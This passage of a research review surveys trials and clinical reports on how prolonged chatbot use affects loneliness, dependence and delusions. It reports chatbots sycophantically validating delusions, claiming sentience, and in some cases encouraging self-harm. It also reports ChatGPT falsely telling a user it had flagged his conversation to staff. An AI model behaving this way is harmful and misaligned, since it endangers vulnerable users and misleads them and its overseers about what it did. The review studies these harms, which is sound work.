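Context affected political answers differently. The students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly guessed those views from the chat history. A model may therefore need to learn something about a person before it can reflect their opinions, though it can excuse their behaviour without doing so.

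Real histories make this study more realistic than tests with invented profiles, but many of the conversations were about coursework and everyday tasks. The researchers measured sycophancy only after the two weeks, so they can't say whether it grew from day to day. Two weeks is also short compared with the months over which some people come to rely on a chatbot. SIM-VAIL also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without stored memory, so its scores may understate how readily the product would agree with a vulnerable regular user.

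## Trials and surveys that follow users over weeks

Simulated users can't grow lonelier or lose touch with their friends. To learn whether real users do, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly over weeks or months, and preferably randomly assign each person a type of chatbot.

### Heavier use and loneliness

In a trial published in March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person struggles to control.

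The first version of the paper reported that the voice chatbots initially seemed to ease loneliness. In an updated analysis, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.

Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the lack of an effect shows only that the versions did not differ detectably, not that four weeks of use is harmless. The link with heavier use doesn't show harm either, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Lonely people may chat more, or some other event may cause both the loneliness and the heavier use. For example, a participant whose partner leaves in the second week will probably be lonelier by the end and have more empty evenings to fill. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*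 (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about users who become isolated. The assistant may contribute to their isolation, they may turn to it because they are isolated, or both.

Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed turned to chatbots because they were isolated. They took their worries to a chatbot because they feared tiring their friends. One remote worker with few outside contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend".

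Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to test whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. The result depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Repeated surveys help establish which change came first, but an unmeasured event could still have caused both.

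### Taking the chatbot away

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but did not differ significantly in mood or broader well-being. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

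The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants replace many such small exchanges. If so, even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could make its users slightly lonelier. The trial therefore provides evidence about using AI assistants in general, but little evidence about engagement-seeking behaviour.

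The study also has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, although a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day. The benefit was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but not for people who used AI more each day, which does not fit the simplest reading of the MIT and OpenAI result, that each extra hour of use adds to loneliness.

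### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested engagement-seeking behaviour more directly. They found a pattern of internal activity in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that makes its replies more relationship-seeking, meaning warmer and more personal, with jokes, simulated feelings and claims of lived experience. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could set a "dose" from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1. The trials used five doses.

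In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant kept the same dose throughout. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

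The table compares the relationship-seeking doses with the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Participants' answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
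| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed because participants tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the others more. The model's weights and its dose stayed the same all month, so the change was mostly in the users. A company that collected ratings only in the first few days would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying a relationship-seeking model, and might train future versions in that direction.

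While enjoyment fell, sadness at the end of each week rose in every group, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending. The pattern is also not a clinical diagnosis.

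They also looked for behavioral signs of attachment. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly on this measure when averaged across doses.

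Attachment and enjoyment peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues then gave the same test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. This is evidence of a trend across successive models, but it doesn't show whether user feedback, deliberate design or something else caused it.

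A month with a relationship-seeking model neither improved nor worsened participants' mental health or social lives. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), which is strong evidence against all but very small average effects over four weeks. A few people could still have been seriously harmed without changing the average much.

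People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy discussions may have helped and the emotional ones made no difference.

Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles make several models more sycophantic when replying to people who were in the wrong. Both results can hold, because Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt about the model, and a more agreeable reply doesn't necessarily make users like the chatbot more.

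### Three weeks of agreement

Adding the relationship-seeking pattern also made Llama more sycophantic, so Kirk and colleagues could not separate the effects of warmth and agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated agreement by giving the same version of GPT-4o different instructions. One chatbot affirmed what users said, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. The trial divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups each had 12 conversations with one of the chatbots over three weeks, and the fourth had none. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

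People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 among people who talked to the neutral one. They also came closer to being as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the neutral group.

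The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. They propose that feeling understood without effort makes human company seem worse by comparison. The data fit that explanation, since the effect was statistically linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as other humans did.

After each session, users of the affirming chatbot also felt better and rated the conversation more helpful than users of the other two chatbots did. The chatbot that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives would therefore have scored best on ratings of single conversations.

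Letting users choose the style might not help. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Trials that found benefits

Other trials have found that chatbots can help, though the benefits were mostly small or short-lived. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app in which De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells. Students with access to the app did slightly better than the comparison group on positive mood, loneliness and belonging. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the result does not depend on comparing heavy users with light ones.

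*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on a trial of a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup in a single session. Among the 173 people who answered a survey a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points with the chatbot and 7.3 points in the control group. The chatbot's advantage was smaller than it had been after a week. Most people were recovering anyway, so without a control group the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.8 points. The trial also shows that engagement can be a poor measure of benefit, since people who need only one session have no reason to come back.

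*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found in experiments that companion apps also relieve loneliness, although Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, describe this effect as temporary.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, looked for a more lasting effect in first-year university students. Some texted a supportive chatbot every day and others texted a randomly chosen human peer. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that daily texting with the peer reduced loneliness over time and worked better than the chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot appeared to ease negative moods and that the researchers found no sign it made students lonelier. The researchers suggest that people also need the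 chance to support someone else, which a chatbot can't really offer.

These results don't contradict the trials that found harm, because the products and the alternatives to using them differed. A chatbot may be better than an evening alone but worse than an evening with a friend, so its effect on a person depends partly on which it replaces.

### A year of use

Randomised trials of this kind rarely last longer than a month, so the evidence about longer use comes mainly from surveys and interviews. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start tended later to rely on them more for companionship and to disclose more about themselves. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose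 from 173 to 217.

Participants who reported heavier use in the second survey also tended to spend less time with other people and have lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Early use did not directly predict well-being a year later once they accounted for initial well-being and later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may not be typical.

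Suh and colleagues asked whether problematic use depends more on who starts using AI or on what they come to use it for. They followed up 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment in 2024, in which some participants had used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional conversations. A year later, these participants did not differ significantly from the others in problematic use, dependence or loneliness after correcting for multiple comparisons.

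How strongly people were motivated to use AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, predicted problematic use a year later. Emotional use, meaning use to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for much of that link, about three times as much as how often people used AI. Of the personal characteristics Suh and colleagues examined, which included loneliness and mental health conditions, only age predicted problematic use. They conclude that companies should watch for a shift towards emotional use instead of trying to identify vulnerable people when they sign up.

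That hypothesis is reasonable, but the study supports it only weakly. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use only at the end, so they did not observe anyone's use becoming more emotional. The problematic-use scale they adapted also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. This overlaps with using it to manage feelings, which may have inflated the link. They call the result for personal characteristics inconclusive because the sample was too small to detect weak effects.

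Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. Those who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition, so the study lost some of the people who may have been most at risk.

The study by Vecchione and colleagues shows more clearly how such a shift might happen, because most of its participants had moved from everyday tasks to personal matters. Over six months, the researchers combined interviews with four-week diaries from eight participants and focus groups with seven. Noticing the change seldom made people stop, often because they had no better source of help. But the study can't show how many people start with the same everyday tasks and never shift, because it recruited only people who already used chatbots for emotional support.

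### What weeks of follow-up can and cannot detect

Several of these results would not have appeared in a single session. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, one conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of use did have an effect. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in daily social contact between the two groups widened over the fortnight.

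Longer studies have their own limitations. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that trial participants talk to chatbots on a schedule and know that researchers are watching, so they may behave differently from people who use one when they feel like it. For example, a ten-minute conversation on a weekday afternoon may not show what happens when someone can't sleep and keeps chatting until three in the morning. Also, only some people are willing to take part, and some of those drop out.

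Four weeks is also short for a harm such as gradually losing friends. The year-long studies cover a more realistic period, but they did not assign anyone a type of chatbot or an amount of use. Most of the trials recruited from the general public or universities rather than clinics, so they provide little evidence about people with OCD or psychosis, the groups for whom the simulations raised particular concern. Even the largest trial could easily miss rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about three of the 2,028 people in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues would show such signs in a given week.

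None of these studies compared the same users before and after a model update. Kirk and colleagues kept their models fixed, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, which helped them identify causes but prevented them from studying updates. Suh and colleagues' participants used systems that changed a great deal during the year, and the researchers could not separate the effects of those changes from changes in the participants themselves.

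A company could run the missing study by giving half of a group of consenting users an update a month or two before the rest, and asking everyone about their sleep, friendships and mood before and after. This would be an ordinary A/B test run for longer, with the survey questions added. OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o so quickly that no group remained on the old version for comparison.

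## Clinical reports, patient records and fieldwork: harms that build up gradually

The trials included few people with a serious mental illness, so evidence about people who fell ill while using a chatbot comes mainly from case reports, transcripts and clinicians' notes. These can show in detail how one person's condition changed, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens and what caused it.

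### How the harms develop

Clinicians have written most about delusions, beliefs that people keep despite strong evidence against them. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review from June 2026, describes a recurring pattern in the reported cases. People start with practical tasks and move on to personal questions, and the chatbot's agreement then strengthens a belief that already matters to them. An early sign is that the person becomes more preoccupied with one theme and less willing to consider that they might be wrong about it.

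Repeated reassurance can do harm even when every answer is correct, as in the OCD loop described in SIM-VAIL. A chatbot that always reassures someone with OCD or severe anxiety gives them no practice in tolerating doubt, a central aim of treatment. The first sign may be that the person asks the same question again in slightly different words. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) mentions reassurance among the things people may come to rely on chatbots for, but there is little clinical evidence of this harm, and SIM-VAIL tested only simulated users.

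Dependence on a chatbot and withdrawal from people tend to develop together. A chatbot never rejects anyone and has no needs of its own, so a socially anxious person may come to prefer it to human company. Each evening with the chatbot feels easier than going out, but the person loses a chance to practise being with people and to hear a friend question a strange idea. Early signs include struggling to stop using the chatbot and keeping in touch with fewer people.

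Lost sleep can be harmful in itself and can worsen the other harms, because exhaustion makes it harder to judge an odd idea. A company could see it in the times at which someone sends messages, without reading them. But sleeplessness is also a common early symptom of mania, so messages at four in the morning may mean that an illness has already begun.

Delayed treatment is the hardest of these harms to see in a chat log, because it is something the patient did not do. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) mention reports of people with cancer who diagnosed themselves with AI search tools and declined the treatment their oncologists recommended, but add that nobody has established a direct causal link. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a June 2026 case report,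 the chatbot also gave advice that conflicted with the clinicians' recommendations. The clinicians thought it was one of several factors that affected how the patient engaged with treatment, but not the main cause of the illness.

### Why no single message need look unsafe

Suppose someone who can't sleep tells a chatbot about a quarrel at work, and it replies kindly and ends with a question. A reviewer would probably approve the reply. If this happens every night for a month, the user loses a lot of sleep, even though the last reply is no worse than the first.

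Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that safety tests should assess the course of a conversation instead of its last message. They say the usual approach is like offering alcohol programmes only to people who already have jaundice. They want tests to record when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, whether it later corrects itself, and how long any safety advice lasts.

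They also argue that transcripts alone are not enough, because two people can write similar messages when one is only exploring an idea and the other has stopped doubting it. After a short conversation, researchers could ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. They could then track the users' sleep and behaviour. For real cases, Morrin and colleagues want patients to be able to donate transcripts, which researchers could link to the patients' health records.

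This is an argument without new measurements, but the article cites evidence that chatbots can behave worse in long conversations. In 2023, Microsoft concluded that its Bing chatbot was more likely to depart from the intended tone in long conversations, and it temporarily capped their length. In an OpenAI test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was steadier. This evidence doesn't establish that the course of a conversation predicts a patient's outcome better than its worst message does. Testing that would require the linked records that Morrin and colleagues propose.

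### The belief-amplification loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a conversation could strengthen a delusion. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In this account, which resembles SIM-VAIL's psychosis loop, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot supports it in fluent, confident language. People readily accept information that fits what they already believe, so the user becomes more certain and says so, which makes the chatbot's next reply more extreme too.

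The user may also come to see the chatbot as a companion, which makes its agreement more persuasive. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Isolation adds to the risk because fewer people are around to question those beliefs.

Two of the paper's authors have seen similar patterns in patients at UK mental health clinics, but the paper calls many aspects of its proposal speculative. The paper's only test used 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides. Each conversation began with the simulated user asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The users had different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six characters, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

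Paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's reply predicted paranoia in the user's next message (0.37). Both estimates control for how paranoid each speaker had already been.

A user and a chatbot can influence each other without a belief growing indefinitely. If the coefficients are points on the rating scale and the effects simply add up, paranoia keeps rising only when each carries over more than about 59% of their previous level from one message to the next, and otherwise it settles. A night's sleep or a sceptical friend could therefore matter a great deal, if either makes the user less convinced by the next morning. This is only an illustration, because the simulation can't show how much of a belief real people carry over. It also shows little about how often chatbots take on such characters, since the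 researchers assigned them.

### Cases of psychosis during chatbot use

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case that Pierre and colleagues published in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness had been using a chatbot for long periods and came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. When clinicians saw her, she was agitated, talking fast and jumping from one idea to the next. Her chat log showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy.

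The clinicians called her illness AI-associated psychosis, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Either can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. All three may also have interacted, for example if the stimulant kept her awake, she spent the extra hours chatting, and the chatbot supported ideas that lack of sleep had made more convincing. The log is good evidence that the chatbot failed to question her belief, but we can't tell from it whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

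*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes another case, in which a 13-year-old girl's parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of confusion, strange behaviour and no sleep. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had taken her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot going back three months, to long before anyone noticed an illness. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

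A clinician who saw only the final week would have missed most of this history. Three months of messages show that the girl's chatbot use came before her illness, but that isn't enough to show that it caused the illness. She also had cold symptoms, a mild fever and a fast heartbeat, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent part of May 2025 convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He had started by asking ChatGPT a question about pi. Toronto Life reports that ChatGPT told him "You've just pierced the veil" 36 messages later, after he had speculated that numbers might change over time.

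*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an exchange of more than a million words and 300 hours, and a crisis that lasted about three weeks. If those hours all fell within the three weeks, the user was chatting for about 14 hours a day. He came to believe that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that he slept badly and lost his appetite.

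Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who include several psychiatrists, count more than fifty times that it reassured him it was. By then, ChatGPT's input already contained weeks of its own agreement. Brooks finally gave up the belief with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini was a different model and had none of that history, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

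In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran the messages through classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. One such message would mean little, but a rate that high over hundreds of hours could be a warning sign. How useful that sign is depends on how often the same classifiers mark messages in ordinary long conversations.

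When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had raised several critical flags and that staff would review the conversation. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A user who believes ChatGPT has sent a report may not send one themselves, so false claims like these could also hide harm from OpenAI.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. A later one suggested giving a thumbs-down to problematic answers. OpenAI could hardly have used a thumbs-down on one answer to detect a harm that took weeks to develop. Adler recommends better staffing for support teams and prompts that encourage people to end long sessions and start new ones. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved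 an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 categories and used a language model to label the messages. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

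Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. In response, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

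In the logs, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both flirt more and stay longer. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

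One user carried such behaviour from one conversation to the next by building, in effect, a memory feature by hand. The user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it.

These rates come from a highly selected group. Some participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They did not study heavy users who came to no harm, and flattery may be almost as common in those users' chats, so the results can't show which of these patterns are dangerous.

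*DelusionEval* (2026) turns similar transcripts from 18 users into a test. It gives current chatbots 677 histories from those conversations and checks their replies for 16 behaviours linked to delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed such behaviours. A company could use the test to compare an update with its predecessor on identical histories. But like OpenAI's long-conversation tests, it can't show whether the updated model would have led the user to that point in the conversation.

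### What patient records add

Patient records cover a known number of patients, unlike case reports and donated transcripts. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the notes of patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. The search covered more than 54,000 patients, according to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*. PsyPost reports that it found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, resolved disagreements through discussion, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. The most common potential harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the most common problems.

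In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. They included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then separated patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis from those who had used AI harmlessly and those who only had delusions about it. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher resolved their disagreements.

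| | Danish region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records searched | about 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients with relevant notes | 126 | 73 |
| Patients judged harmed, or possibly harmed | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Patients with worse delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish rate of harm is about five times as high as the other study's, and most of that difference disappears when both studies count only delusions or psychosis. Both denominators include patients who never used a chatbot, so neither rate measures the risk of using one.

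Both studies probably missed many cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) reports that in surveys in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for mental health. If only 5% of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 2,700 people, but the notes mention chatbots for just 126. Clinicians can record chatbot use only if the patient brings it up or they ask. Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish research, told Healthcare in Europe that greater staff awareness probably explains part of the rise in recorded cases.

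In 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. The raters placed no cases in the category for harmful stories that the patient and chatbot developed together, although the Brooks case fits that description well. They worked from clinicians' notes, which may not describe a conversation in enough detail to reveal such a pattern.

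Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose AI use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication, so most of the first-episode patients had not been well before. Clinicians may also ask new patients about their recent habits more than they ask patients they have treated for years.

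Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model may have contributed, but the months after its release make up more than half of the study period, and both chatbot use and awareness of the problem were growing. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation.

### Other explanations

Heavy chatbot use can be a result of illness as well as a cause. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and a chatbot will reply at any hour, so thousands of messages may be a symptom of the episode. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that illness leads to heavy use, and suggest that this use could then worsen the illness. If so, the chatbot would still be doing harm, but removing it would not prevent the illness.

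Some cases are also likely to be coincidences. If a quarter or more of the population uses chatbots for mental health, many people who become psychotic will have used one in the weeks before, even if it had no effect. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That conclusion about causation is fair, but the transcripts are direct evidence on the narrower question of whether chatbots support delusions when users express them.

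Some people also benefit from chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which users reported feeling happier, gaining helpful insights and having fewer suicidal thoughts. People who feel better may never mention a chatbot to a psychiatrist, so searches of clinical notes are a poor way to find them.

None of these sources shows that the system had drifted. The case reports and record studies did not compare versions of a model, and Moore and colleagues had too little data to tell whether GPT-5 behaved differently from GPT-4o. Adler's analysis covers a conversation that changed, but transcripts can't show whether OpenAI altered the weights during it. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o can't explain the episode by itself, because OpenAI had withdrawn it before May. Most of what happened in these cases could have happened even if the weights had not changed.

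### Declining vigilance in radiotherapy planning

Harm can also build up slowly when a system does nothing to please its users. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists who had started to use an AI program for planning radiotherapy. The program generates a plan for directing radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, which staff then review and adjust. The researchers studied 42 staff in a five-site hospital system through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

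In the early results, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who designs treatment plans, used to draw up three or four candidates by hand and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the program's version. "It looks good enough," she said. She made no errors and her plans stayed acceptable, so the hospital's figures showed no problem.

Staff became more worried as the year went on. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that he now sensed less often that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the program and took longer than they once had. Experienced staff, at least, remained more vigilant with rare or complicated cases, but less experienced colleagues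 sometimes trusted the program even then.

The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from staff's own accounts. The researchers had no comparison group and no formal test of skill from before the program arrived. During the year they also added a feature that showed who had made earlier decisions and why, so staff were not using the same tool throughout. The change in how many plans the dosimetrist tried is firmer evidence because the researchers observed it directly, but it concerns only one person.

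Staff relied on the program because it was fast and usually right, and that seems to have been enough to make some of them check it less, even though it did not flatter them or try to prolong their use of it. A few took their own precautions. One made at least one plan a week without the program, and another ran a weekly contest to predict its output. Managers had less reason to act because every figure they tracked was improving, and one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

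## Learning systems built for health care

Some health apps are designed to adapt. Their developers decide beforehand what the app may change, which result it should improve and how often it updates. Hospitals also use prediction models that developers may retrain on later patients, and such a model can distort its own training data even though nobody rewards it for winning approval.

### How a health app learns when to send a prompt

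An app that uses reinforcement learning to manage its reminders decides at set moments, called decision points, whether to send a prompt, based on data such as the time of day and the user's recent behaviour. It then measures what the user does and converts the result into a reward. Every day or week, it uses the accumulated results to update its policy, which gives the probability of sending a prompt in each situation.

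The policy uses probabilities because an app that always did what had worked best so far might never find something that works better. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a physical activity app that sets a minimum probability for both sending and not sending a suggestion, partly for this reason. The randomness also lets researchers compare what people do after a suggestion with what they do without one.

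What the app learns depends on what its developers count as success. *Supporting Adolescent Engagement with Artificial Intelligence–Driven Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions* (Giovanelli, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) calls engagement with an app "little e" and engagement in the healthy behaviour it promotes "Big E". *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that rewarded each type of engagement. Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth, based its reward on brushing. MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, rewarded engagement with the app and its prompts.

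Oralytics had a sensor in the toothbrush, while MiWaves relied on users to report their own cannabis use. The MiWaves algorithm could have raised its reward by getting people to use the app more, even if their cannabis use stayed the same. But it could only send or withhold a prompt, which limited how much it could increase app use.

### Writing a delayed cost into the reward

A reminder can help tonight and do harm later, because people who get too many may stop paying attention. Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that normally credits each action only with its immediate result. A more complex algorithm could estimate how each prompt changes the user's later responses. But Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, expected too little data for that, with only 140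 decisions per person and very variable brushing. They instead subtracted an estimate of the later harm at the moment the app sent a prompt:

reward = brushing score − cost of the prompt

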